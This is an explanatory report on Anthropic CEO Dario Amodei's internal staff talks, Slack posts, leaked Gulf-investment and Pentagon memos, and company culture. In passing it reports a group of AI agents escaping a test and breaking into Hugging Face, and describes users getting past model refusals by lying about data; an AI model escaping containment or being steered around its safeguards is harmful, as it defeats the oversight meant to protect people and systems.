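# Dario Amodei's "Dario Vision Quest" talks and internal memos at Anthropic

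## How the talks and the Slack channel work

Every two weeks, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the whole staff an hour-long talk called the Dario Vision Quest, or DVQ. Between talks he writes to employees on Slack, a workplace chat service. He aims to be blunter in both than he is in public. A few of his written messages have leaked.

Amodei worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where he was vice president of research and helped develop the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to his host at a Council on Foreign Relations event. He left in December 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues after disagreements with OpenAI's leadership over how to build AI. They launched Anthropic four weeks later, according to AFP's *Five things to know about Anthropic* (2026). The company makes the Claude models, and its stated mission is to get the world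 safely through the arrival of very powerful AI. 凤凰网's *从拒绝马斯克到共同创立Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal profile, put Anthropic's market value at about $1.18 trillion on November 20, 2026, just after the company listed on the stock market.

### The talk

Amodei has given the fullest description of a DVQ. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ended a long interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, by asking how a technology executive comes to write 50-page memos every few months. Patel added that, according to press reports, Amodei wrote many more inside the company.

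Amodei said that he speaks to the company every two weeks, with a three- or four-page document, about three or four topics. These can include events inside Anthropic, its models and products, the rest of the industry, and the wider world as it relates to AI, including geopolitics. He tells staff what he and the company's leadership think about each topic, then answers questions. He said a large fraction of the company attends, some in person and some by video.

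Amodei uses the name DVQ for both the talk and the document. The document is four pages long, roughly a page per topic, and would take about fifteen minutes to read aloud. He speaks for an hour, so most of the talk is improvised or at least not written down.

Someone else came up with the name "Dario Vision Quest", though Amodei did not say who. In several Native American traditions, a vision quest is a rite in which a person goes off alone to fast and wait for guidance. Amodei told Patel that he tried to fight the name because it made him sound as if he were going away to smoke peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, but people kept using it.

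Accounts differ on how often the talks happen. In August 2025 Palazzolo, in *AI Agenda*, a newsletter of the technology news site The Information, wrote of "monthly" Dario Vision Quests about the future of AI, with "more than slight religious overtones." In February 2026 Amodei said they happened every two weeks. In August 2026 Palazzolo and two colleagues published a long profile of Amodei in The Information, drawing on investors, employees and former employees. In the Chinese version, 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), he holds a meeting twice a month to which every employee is invited, opens a sprawling document and talks at length about AI, politics, war and human society. Since Palazzolo worked on both reports, the talks probably became more frequent between August 2025 and February 2026, though "monthly" may have been a loose word in a newsletter.

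"Sprawling" is an odd word for a document of three or four pages. The document may have grown by the summer. But the Chinese adjective, 庞杂, can mean jumbled as well as bulky, and that would fit a text of any length that jumps from product plans to a war.

Founded's undated *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly* adds that Amodei speaks without slides, and it reports that 2,500 people dial in. That figure is the size of the entire staff in February 2026, and Amodei claimed only that a large fraction of the staff attends. Fortune published much the same description three times: in February 2026 by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*; in October by Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*; and in another article that repeats the February wording. All three rest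 on the February interview, so the October article, despite its new headcount, is not evidence that the talks still had the same format that month. The most recent independent description is from August.

The interview may be a fair guide to what a DVQ sounds like. At the end, Patel said it would have to do in place of an external Dario Vision Quest, and Amodei agreed that it was a little like one. They had discussed how far current training methods will go, how fast businesses adopt AI, how much computing power Anthropic should buy, how AI labs will make a profit, what regulation might do, and whether China should have its own data centers full of advanced AI. That closing exchange was a pleasantry and so is thin evidence, but the subjects overlap heavily with the ones Amodei had just listed, apart from the internal business.

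### The Slack channel

Amodei posts in the channel on no fixed schedule. He told Patel that he writes "a bunch of things" there and comments a lot, often because he has noticed something at the company or someone has asked a question. Anthropic also surveys its staff, and he writes about the concerns they raise. Employees therefore influence much of what he covers on Slack, whereas he chooses the topics of his talks himself.

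Other Anthropic employees do this too, as Amol Avasare, the company's head of growth, explained on a podcast in the spring of 2026. They keep personal Slack channels, called notebooks, where they post what they are working on and thinking about, much as people do on X. Colleagues can read these notebooks, including those from the research side of the company. Digital Today, retelling a Business Insider report of April 6, 2026, wrote that every employee has one. The Mainstream's *Anthropic promotes open dissent culture, encourages employees to challenge CEO publicly* quotes Avasare as saying "not everyone has one," which is better evidence because it is a direct quotation.

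Amodei's channel is one of these notebooks, and staff can answer him in it. Avasare said that after one all-hands meeting (quite possibly a DVQ), an employee who disliked one of Amodei's remarks said so in Amodei's channel, where others could see it, and a big debate followed. If that is typical, the channel lets staff continue the discussion after the questions at the end of a talk have to stop.

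In *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, Albergotti (2026) wrote in March that Amodei had acted as a "wise professor" from the company's start, thinking aloud on Slack and trusting employees to keep what he said to themselves. According to Albergotti, he stayed this open as Anthropic grew from a small research group into a company raising tens of billions of dollars.

Amodei's habit of writing to colleagues goes back at least to 2017, when, he told Patel, he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis," which argued that raw computing power, data and training time matter far more than clever techniques. According to the August 2026 profile, as 凤凰网 translated it, he wrote his OpenAI memos on a computer with no connection to Wi-Fi or any outside network, then printed them and handed them to colleagues, where others would have used Google Docs. He also made many of his team's Slack channels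 and much of its code private. A general love of openness therefore doesn't explain the Anthropic channel, where he shares with the whole company rather than just his own team but still expects the contents to stay inside it.

Amodei and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, give different impressions of how long the posts are. Amodei told Patel, "I wouldn't say I write essays internally," and went on to describe the DVQ document and the channel. Douglas reportedly spoke in early 2026 of posts as long as essays. The writing that outsiders have seen fits Douglas's description better. Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, wrote that Amodei frequently sends employees "long missives" that almost never get out. Palazzolo reported that one memo to staff, from late February 2026, was 1,600 words long, which is about twice the length of a newspaper opinion column and a little shorter than a DVQ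 document.

But the texts that reach reporters are a skewed sample, since short comments are unlikely to be leaked. Amodei's remark that he comments a lot suggests that many of his posts are short. Patel had also just asked him about 50-page memos, and compared with those, 1,600 words may not feel like an essay to Amodei. The two men are probably describing the same channel and disagreeing about what counts as an essay.

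### Why Amodei addresses everyone at once

Amodei relies on talks and written messages partly because of Anthropic's size. The company had 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026), about 2,500 when Amodei spoke to Patel, and 3,500 by October 2026. Amodei said that it had become hard to be directly involved in training the models, launching them and building the products. He also argued that leaders, and he especially, have to explain the company's purpose, strategy and values, and the reasons for what it does. A chief executive can't explain all this to 2,500 people individually, so he has to write or speak to the whole company.

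Amodei speaks to employees himself instead of leaving it to managers because, he said, direct contact has a value that is hard to get when a message goes down a chain "six levels deep." He did not say what gets lost, but presumably each manager shortens the message and adapts it to the team, so the reasons for a decision are dropped before the decision itself. Questions passed up the chain have the same problem.

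Dario Amodei has just one direct report, Fortune noted in June 2026, while Daniela Amodei, the company's president, manages daily operations and the executive team. Management experts told Fortune that having many direct reports can speed communication and keep a leader close to the business. Dario Amodei gives up almost all of that benefit, so the talks and the Slack channel have to make up for some of it.

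Amodei speaks candidly to staff because of trust. In public, companies use what he calls "corpo speak," a guarded, defensive way of talking. He thinks this is often necessary because the audience is huge and some people will read any statement in bad faith. He thinks he can drop it among colleagues he trusts and be "entirely unfiltered." He wants a reputation inside the company for telling staff the truth, calling things what they are and admitting problems.

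This argument depends heavily on hiring, as Amodei partly acknowledged when he said that Anthropic tries to hire people it can trust. Palazzolo's August 2025 piece for The Information offers some outside support. It described a behavioral interview that carries more weight at Anthropic than at most firms and focuses more on ethics. An engineer who went through the process told her that recruiters often ask former colleagues and friends about the candidates' character. It is unclear whether any screening can be reliable enough for 3,500 people, since any one of them could forward a post.

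Amodei believes the approach works. He told Patel that some other AI companies, which he didn't name, are starting to lose coherence as they grow, with people fighting one another, while Anthropic has done "an extraordinarily good job, even if not perfect" of holding together. He is not a neutral judge of that. Besides the talks, he credited his sister, the other co-founders, the people Anthropic hires and the working environment.

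The best-known figure from the interview is Amodei's rough estimate that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure the culture is good. Fortune's articles went beyond what he said, rounding this up to almost half his time and calling culture the most important thing he does each day. The estimate also covers more than the DVQ. If he works 50 hours a week, a third of his time is about 33 hours every two weeks, and the talk takes one of them. Preparing the document and writing on Slack must account for some of the rest, but Amodei gave no breakdown, and "culture" could include almost any conversation a chief executive has with staff.

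Quiroz-Gutierrez compared these practices to the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater Associates. Dalio encourages employees to give honest feedback to anyone, including senior people, and argues that this raises the firm's standards. Some critics say a culture of unrestrained candor can make people more closed off.

The comparison with Bridgewater fits the notebook channel better than the DVQs. Dalio's method has employees judge one another's work, while a DVQ is mostly Amodei being frank with everyone else, and employees can listen without exposing themselves. In the notebook channel, an employee can tell the chief executive he was wrong in front of colleagues. The critics' worry would also apply there. Some people will enjoy that kind of argument, but others will read the thread, decide they would rather not disagree with the boss in front of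 the whole company, and say nothing. We can't tell from Avasare's story of a lively debate how many people stay silent for that reason.

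## What the leaked memos show

Amodei says he is blunter with staff than with the public, and two leaked messages let readers check this. In one, which reached the press in July 2025, he explained why Anthropic would seek money from Gulf monarchies. In the other, written on February 27, 2026, he attacked OpenAI and the Trump administration a few hours after the government cut Anthropic off.

### The Gulf investment memo

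Amodei told employees on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. This was a change from its policy of avoiding money from authoritarian governments. The American Bazaar cited an earlier CNBC report that Anthropic had turned down Saudi money. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) called the plan an ethical reversal, though perhaps one that AI companies can't avoid.

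Amodei argued that Anthropic needed the capital to stay competitive. He admitted that the investment would enrich people he called "dictators," according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*, which credits Wired with the story. He called this "a real downside" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it." "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote. But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was too difficult a principle to run a business on, so Anthropic would go ahead.

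The conclusion doesn't follow from these steps alone. Hardly any company could live by the principle Amodei rejected, since it would have to vet every customer and shareholder. But a critic could accept that some bad people will profit from Anthropic and still think it shouldn't sell a stake to an authoritarian government. To answer that critic, Amodei also needs the premise that Anthropic does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by enriching these rulers.

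People who disagree about the memo mostly disagree about that premise. Those who believe that a safety-minded company at the front makes AI safer will accept large compromises to keep it there, while those who believe Anthropic is speeding up a race will say that it created its own need for capital. Futurism took the second view, complaining that companies which had banked on ethics were dropping it in the rush for funding. The memo's argument also has no obvious limit, since the same reasoning would justify taking more money from a worse investor if the next generation of models costs more.

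A defender of Amodei could reply that Gulf funds would put their money into another AI company instead, so a refusal would hurt Anthropic more than the rulers. That is a fair answer to the worry about enriching them, but a weaker one to the worry about influence, because a government that owns shares, and might be asked for more money later, has some hold over the company even if nobody mentions it. Even a 1% stake would be worth nearly $12 billion at Anthropic's market value of November 20, 2026.

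Amodei has been more selective in his public language about autocracy than he was in the Gulf memo, where he frankly used a harsh word for people whose money he wanted. Seven months after the memo leaked, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* of using AI to defend democracies and "to defeat our autocratic adversaries." The United Arab Emirates and Qatar are autocracies but also American partners, so he did not contradict himself outright.

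The leak brought Anthropic some bad headlines but apparently did little other damage, and it did not stop the plan. In June 2026, The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* described Abu Dhabi as a part-owner of the company and asked how that fitted with its wish to keep AI away from repressive regimes. That criticism concerns Anthropic's ownership and would be just as strong if the memo had stayed private. The memo may even help Anthropic slightly, since it is evidence that Amodei saw the problem and raised it with his staff.

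### The Pentagon memo

In fall 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026, and Amodei publicly refused the day before. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk," a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

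Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei wrote to more than 2,000 employees that same day, apparently on Slack. The Information published the memo on March 4. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* gives long extracts that contain much more argument than the headlines suggested.

OpenAI had agreed that the Pentagon could use its models for "all lawful purposes," with a technical "safety layer" to prevent abuses. Amodei called such layers "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater." He argued that a model can't determine whether a human will approve a strike before a weapon fires, whether the data it is analyzing comes from Americans or foreigners, or whether the people concerned consented to its collection. Models sometimes refuse requests, but a user can often get around a refusal by lying about the data.

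He was just as doubtful about the legal protections. The Pentagon's rule that a human must be involved in firing weapons is a Biden-era department policy that Hegseth could change on his own. On surveillance, Amodei told staff that late in the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data." He found this "very suspicious," because the phrase covered exactly the case that worried Anthropic most. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, notes that the government has often maintained that it may legally buy commercial data on US citizens in bulk. A promise to stay within the law would therefore not rule out such purchases.

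This is the best part of the memo, and later events partly supported it. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and OpenAI added stronger language on surveillance. Lawyers still doubted the new language, because a ban on "deliberate" surveillance might not cover data the government collected incidentally.

But a similar objection applies to Anthropic's own safeguards, which Amodei was comparing with an imperfect technical barrier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic's two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it relied on a promise from officials Amodei had just accused of lying. Breaking the contract would have legal consequences, but Anthropic would first have had to find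 out about the breach.

In the rest of the memo, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were telling the public "straight up lies." He accused Altman of undercutting public support for Anthropic so that the administration could punish it more easily. He also attacked Palantir, the data company through which Anthropic supplied government agencies, for assuming that Anthropic only needed something to placate unhappy employees. He wrote that the public and the media saw Anthropic as "the heroes," and that he now had to make sure OpenAI's account did not persuade OpenAI's own employees, who were "sort of a gullible bunch." According to Nolan, he called OpenAI's supporters "Twitter morons."

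Amodei told staff that the administration's "real reasons" for disliking Anthropic were political. The company hadn't donated to Trump, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a Trump political fund. Amodei said Anthropic also hadn't given Trump "dictator-style praise," while Altman had. He said the company had supported AI regulation, told the truth about issues such as job losses, and kept to its red lines.

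Two federal courts have since reached different conclusions about the government's motives. On August 27, 2026, the district court in California ruled that the administration had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a broader law. The judges found, two to one, that the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused an essential contract term, not because it favored regulation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

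One court has supported Amodei's general suspicion of political punishment, although it was discussing criticism and he had put donations first. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) offers slight support for the donations theory. It described a possible settlement in which Anthropic would have donated to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings scheme for children. But this was a reporter's sketch of a compromise, and it hardly proves why the talks failed.

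### What Amodei and Anthropic were saying in public

On February 26, the day before the memo, Amodei published his refusal. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" drop its two restrictions. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the next day, Anthropic attributed the impasse to the same two restrictions and said it had negotiated in good faith. Neither text has anything like the memo's attack on OpenAI or its theory about donations. On March 3, Amodei told a Morgan Stanley conference that Anthropic and the department had much more in common than they had differences.

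Amodei's emails with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official handling the talks, became public through the lawsuit rather than a leak. In January, Amodei assured Michael of Anthropic's "tremendous respect and deference" for the department's expertise. He also told Michael that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

Amodei took the same position on Claude in the emails, the public statements and the memo. Staff got more detail, such as the story about the deleted phrase, much of which would have been useful to the public. Most of what he told only staff was his opinion of other people's motives. The Information observed that he had stayed calm in public even while Michael was calling him a "liar" with a "God-complex" on X.

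### The apology and the cost

On March 5, a day after the leak, Amodei (2026) apologized for the post's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He wrote that Anthropic had not leaked the post or asked anyone to, and that he had written it within hours of three damaging announcements, on "a difficult day for the company." He also said it was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views." According to The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Apologizes to Administration Over Leaked Memo*, he also regretted writing something so "casual."

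How much Amodei took back is unclear, because his apology for the tone withdrew none of his claims, but his denial that these were his considered views could apply to all of them. He did not mention Altman, OpenAI's staff or the remark about praising Trump, although The Information had suggested the day before that fully apologizing for at least that remark might be his best hope. The outdated parts presumably include his account of OpenAI's contract, which OpenAI had since revised.

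Some readers thought Amodei had apologized too much. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* described the statement as corporate groveling that would have alarmed people under any earlier administration. But the statement's friendliest line, about having more in common than differences, repeated what he had told the Morgan Stanley conference before the leak. He was already trying to calm things down, and the memo made that harder.

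The timing suggests that the leaked memo hurt Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon, but it can't have caused the formal designation, which Hegseth signed on March 3, a day before the leak. On the morning of March 4, Michael was still sending Amodei contract language, with the comment "I think we are very close here." The memo leaked that day, and on March 5 Michael announced that there was no active negotiation with Anthropic. The Information wrote that the memo "derailed talks with the Pentagon," and Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) reported that it had put negotiations in jeopardy.

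The leak may well have ended the last attempt at a deal, but the timing doesn't prove it. Michael had also written that he was running out of time. In late March, a source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that his bottom line was still "all lawful uses," the term Anthropic had refused. The people who believed the two sides had been very close to agreement were mostly at Anthropic or advising Amodei. If they were right, the leak was costly, because insiders estimated that tens of billions of dollars in contracts were at risk over the coming years.

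Michael cited The Information's article about the memo in a March 17 court declaration, but the California court noted that Hegseth's decision did not mention the memo and that nothing suggested the government knew of it at the time. Even after the leak, Amodei held discussions with White House officials on April 17 about Mythos, Anthropic's new model, which the court described in its order as "productive and constructive."

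Anthropic also lost some goodwill in its own industry. Nolan reported that the memo annoyed people who had taken Anthropic's side, partly because many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's red lines. OpenAI itself was lobbying to have the designation lifted. Calling OpenAI's staff gullible was a poor way to treat allies, and it probably did more harm than the harsher words about Altman, who was already a rival.

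### Whether staff can be addressed without a filter

Even if Amodei is right to trust his staff, sharing memos with this many people is risky. If each of 2,500 employees had a one-in-100,000 chance of passing any given memo to a reporter, each memo would have about a 2.5% chance of leaking, and after 28 memos at least one leak would be more likely than not. These figures are only illustrative, and the real risk surely varies by memo. It is presumably highest for the angriest memos, which reporters want most and some employees will find hardest to accept.

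The two leaks also did very different amounts of harm. Amodei wrote candidly in the Gulf memo about one of Anthropic's own compromises, and he could stand by it afterward. The Pentagon memo contained his candid views of a rival, a business partner and a government he was still negotiating with, all of whom could read it five days later. Employees can reasonably want to know what their chief executive thinks of such people, but it is much safer for him to write candidly about his own company's compromises.

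Amodei had some reason to take the risk. His staff had just watched the government blacklist their company, and a rival was offering a rosier account of the same dispute. A person briefed on the matter told Reuters, as quoted by The Decoder, that Amodei could not give in without alienating a core group of employees and customers. He needed those employees to understand why Anthropic had refused, and the technical half of the memo explained this well, though the memo could have done so without the insults.

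The apology did more harm to Amodei's reputation for candor with staff than the leak did. On March 5 he said publicly that the leaked message did not reflect his considered views. If that was true, he had given more than 2,000 people a hasty judgment about other people's honesty. If he said it mainly to be diplomatic, the apology was an example of "corpo speak," and his staff could see him using it about his own words. Most likely, he regretted the abuse but still believed most of the argument. Even so, an employee reading his next angry post would have reason to wait a few days before taking it as his settled view.

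## Effects on company culture and public statements

### Whether employees argue back

Amodei's frankness can improve Anthropic's decisions only if employees are willing to tell him when he is wrong. On Lenny's Podcast in April 2026, Amol Avasare, the head of growth, said they are, citing the debate in Amodei's Slack channel. Avasare is a senior manager praising his employer, so accounts from former employees are a useful check.

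In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) wrote that Anthropic's leadership was "very responsive to criticism" when he held a junior job there in 2022 and 2023. He doubted that the company's alignment methods would keep working as models grew, and he thought it was pursuing dull commercial uses to pay for bigger models. But he couldn't win any of these arguments because he found the other side so persuasive, and he decided he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence.

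Vendrov described a few months from memory and warned readers not to take his account as a description of Anthropic in general. Still, a company can welcome criticism without changing much. Open debate favors whoever has the most practice and information, so an employee who has only a sense that something is wrong is at a disadvantage against a chief executive who explains the company's strategy to everyone every two weeks.

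Better evidence that staff can disagree came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that colleagues called his posts "broadly accurate" and that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Few companies preparing to sell shares would tolerate such statements from their staff, and fewer would have leaders who agreed with them.

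But Amodei also kept building AI. paddo concluded that if the chief executive agrees with the whistleblower, they were never arguing about the facts. This slightly overstates their agreement, since two people can agree that a danger is real but disagree about how large it is or whether one company's withdrawal would reduce it. But it does describe a problem for dissenters at Anthropic, because Amodei may accept most of their case and still draw a different conclusion.

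In late November, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources, that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) said these employees had begun to suspect that their leaders cared too much about winning to listen. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next frontier model. Staff pressure may have contributed to the decision, but OpenAI announced a similar step within hours, and both companies also faced many outside critics. Because the Axios interviews covered both labs, they are a poor guide to how many people at Anthropic feel this way.

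### New hires and money

Citing one anonymous source familiar with the matter, Axios reported on August 3, 2026, that Amodei was concerned that new hires were coming for the money and not the mission. Landymore (2026) relayed the report in Futurism under the headline *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, but the insult is the publication's wording, not Amodei's.

It is at least plausible. Anthropic pays very well. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reported that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the offer price in November, and that about 600 of the 5,300 employees, not counting the founders, had more than $100 million each. (Fortune had put the staff at 3,500 a month earlier, so one of its counts is probably out of date or leaves some people out.) In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan,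 2026), three former employees and two people familiar with the company said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

Employees at Anthropic already had mixed motives in 2022. Vendrov remembered a lunch that year at which someone said they had all come because they worried about existential risk. A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and an awkward pause followed. When the company brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote on Slack that it set the wrong tone and that he would prefer rice and beans. Anthropic's leaders were already using Slack to tell staff what kind of company it was when it had only a few dozen employees.

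The money is probably a bigger problem among longtime employees than among the newcomers Amodei reportedly worries about. People who joined early tend to hold the most shares, so they would lose the most if Anthropic stopped training new models and its share price fell. Amodei is also most likely to take their objections seriously. Promises to give money away weaken their incentive to oppose stopping but don't remove it. Founders have pledged 80% of their equity and employees 50%, according to *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d’Ancona, 2026), and someone who keeps half of $100 million could still lose a lot if the share price fell.

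In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. At a conference in 2024, he described a more formal version, where the new employee sends the rival a document listing their reasons. After this has happened five times, he said, the other company "gets really sick of it" and sets up a team to do the same thing as Anthropic.

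Amodei says this works "almost without fail," but he doesn't give a count of companies or practices. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique on the forum LessWrong, lends some support when it concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The request may also affect the person who carries it out, because someone who has written to OpenAI explaining why Anthropic is the more responsible company may find it harder to change their mind later.

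### The charge of a creed

Outsiders often describe Anthropic in religious terms. Palazzolo heard religious overtones in the DVQs, and The Information put the idea in the headline of its August 2026 profile of Amodei by Weinberg and colleagues, *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*. In *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, Olson called safety a kind of ideology at Anthropic and Amodei "its high priest and visionary." d'Ancona wrote of people who "believe absolutely in their own rectitude." Manthorpe's *Notes on Anthropic* was milder, describing an unusually strong corporate culture and "a company with Beliefs."

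The vocabulary is weak evidence, since journalists like it and pick it up from one another. Olson counts the culture as a commercial strength that helps Anthropic release products so efficiently. The serious worry is that employees may share Amodei's assumptions so completely that nobody at the company notices when his judgment fails.

Zarkesh's *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) gives the most careful account of how this could happen. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in the late summer of 2026. He still believes that Amodei cares immensely about the world and that Anthropic hires altruistic people, but he thinks the problem starts with this altruism. People who believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. That justification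 depends on the rivals looking worse, so the company has an incentive to think badly of them, especially OpenAI and Sam Altman. Employees who have built their identity on doing good also find it very uncomfortable to ask whether their work does harm. Zarkesh wrote that he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

Amodei's contempt for OpenAI's motives in the Pentagon memo fits this account well. The memo is a single angry message, but he sent it to everyone at Anthropic, where his opinion of OpenAI probably matters most.

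In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) argues a related point from a business perspective. He concludes that Anthropic feels free to pursue its business interests aggressively, and even to challenge the US government, because it believes in its own commitment to safety. Some former allies have lost patience with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed."

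Anthropic's spokesperson replied to Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and had tried to show that a lab can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Amodei gave a much fuller answer in October to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had published a list of complaints about Anthropic. In the exchange, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei thanked Calvin and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't attract harsh criticism almost daily. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration. He then listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as backing California's AI safety law, restricting biological uses of its models, delaying the release of Mythos and refusing the Pentagon's terms.

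This is a good answer to the accusation that Anthropic's principles are only for show. It is a weaker answer to Zarkesh, who grants that Anthropic is sincere but objects that sincere people can talk themselves into bad decisions. Amodei could have made every decision on his list for good reasons, and there could still be no one able to stop him from acting on bad ones.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a critic's argument that Anthropic is under strong pressure to appear to share its staff's values because it wants to keep their talent and loyalty. The critic means this as an accusation, but the same pressure gives employees leverage. They can leave, and as Coxon demonstrated, the public may pay attention when they do. However, their leverage depends on how well informed they are, and on many questions they get their information from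 Amodei.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favors a check on Amodei from outside Anthropic. He accepts that Amodei's fears may be genuine and argues that they are a reason to stop entrusting him with so much power. Amodei has gone some way toward outside oversight by inviting in embedded evaluators. These are outside experts with access like an employee's, who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They can report what they find but cannot veto the company's decisions.

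Anthropic's staff seem able to question the leadership, despite what critics say, but the critics seem closer to the truth about which doubts lead people to leave. Hubinger can say publicly that AI may well kill everyone and keep his job. Coxon and Zarkesh came to doubt that Anthropic should be racing at the frontier, and both quit. Others may share those doubts and stay, but Anthropic most easily accepts dissent about how dangerous AI is, because Amodei largely agrees with it.

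### From internal talks to public essays

Amodei's public essays mostly leave out the product strategy he discusses in the DVQs but cover much of the rest, including geopolitics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what powerful AI could do for biology, neuroscience, poor countries, peace, and work and meaning. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) discusses the dangers, and Quartz summarized its remedies as transparency laws, limits on chip exports and mandatory disclosure of how models behave. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) covers safety regulation, jobs and taxes, scientific progress, civil liberties and geopolitics.

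The essays and talks overlap in subject, but this means little because "AI, the industry and the world" covers almost anything the head of an AI company might publish. Amodei evidently sees the two as parts of the same habit, since he answered Patel's question about the essays by describing the talks. But he did not tell Patel that any essay began as a DVQ.

Individual arguments are easier to trace from internal to public statements. Amodei certainly gave his advice to new hires inside the company before he put it in the November essay, though he had also told a conference audience about it two years earlier. Similarly, he told staff in the Pentagon memo about the government's interest in analyzing bulk data, then warned in the June essay that AI could use widely available information to work out the most private details of every citizen's life, which current civil liberties law does not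 anticipate. But he had made the same legal point to the Pentagon's negotiator in January, before he wrote the memo.

At least one phrase appeared in Amodei's public writing before he used it with staff. In the January essay, he warned that clumsy regulation could produce "safety theater," according to Quartz, and a month later he used the same phrase to staff about OpenAI's safeguards. It is a fairly common variation on "security theater," so this shows only that he uses much the same language with both audiences.

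Amodei is much more tactful about other people in his essays than he is with staff. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it would be a mistake to dismiss this as one company's failure, and that every frontier lab should act as if it had happened to them. Six months earlier, he had told staff that OpenAI's account of its Pentagon deal was full of lies.

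### The pace of AI development

During 2026, Amodei changed his public position on how fast AI should advance, and Anthropic's conduct did not always change in the same direction. In January he wanted limited rules, with stronger ones only if the evidence of danger became stronger. In February Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The new version dropped the company's earlier pledge to unilaterally stop training a model if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards.

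Amodei later defended the change to Calvin as necessary for flexibility. Zarkesh counts it among several safety policies that gave way to competition. These explanations are compatible, since a company mostly wants flexibility about whether to stop when its rivals might continue.

In June Amodei compared governments to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In his view, AI was moving too fast for politics, and politics needed to speed up. He proposed that outside experts test the most powerful models, much as regulators test aircraft, and that governments have the power to block a dangerous one, but he did not yet ask the companies to slow down.

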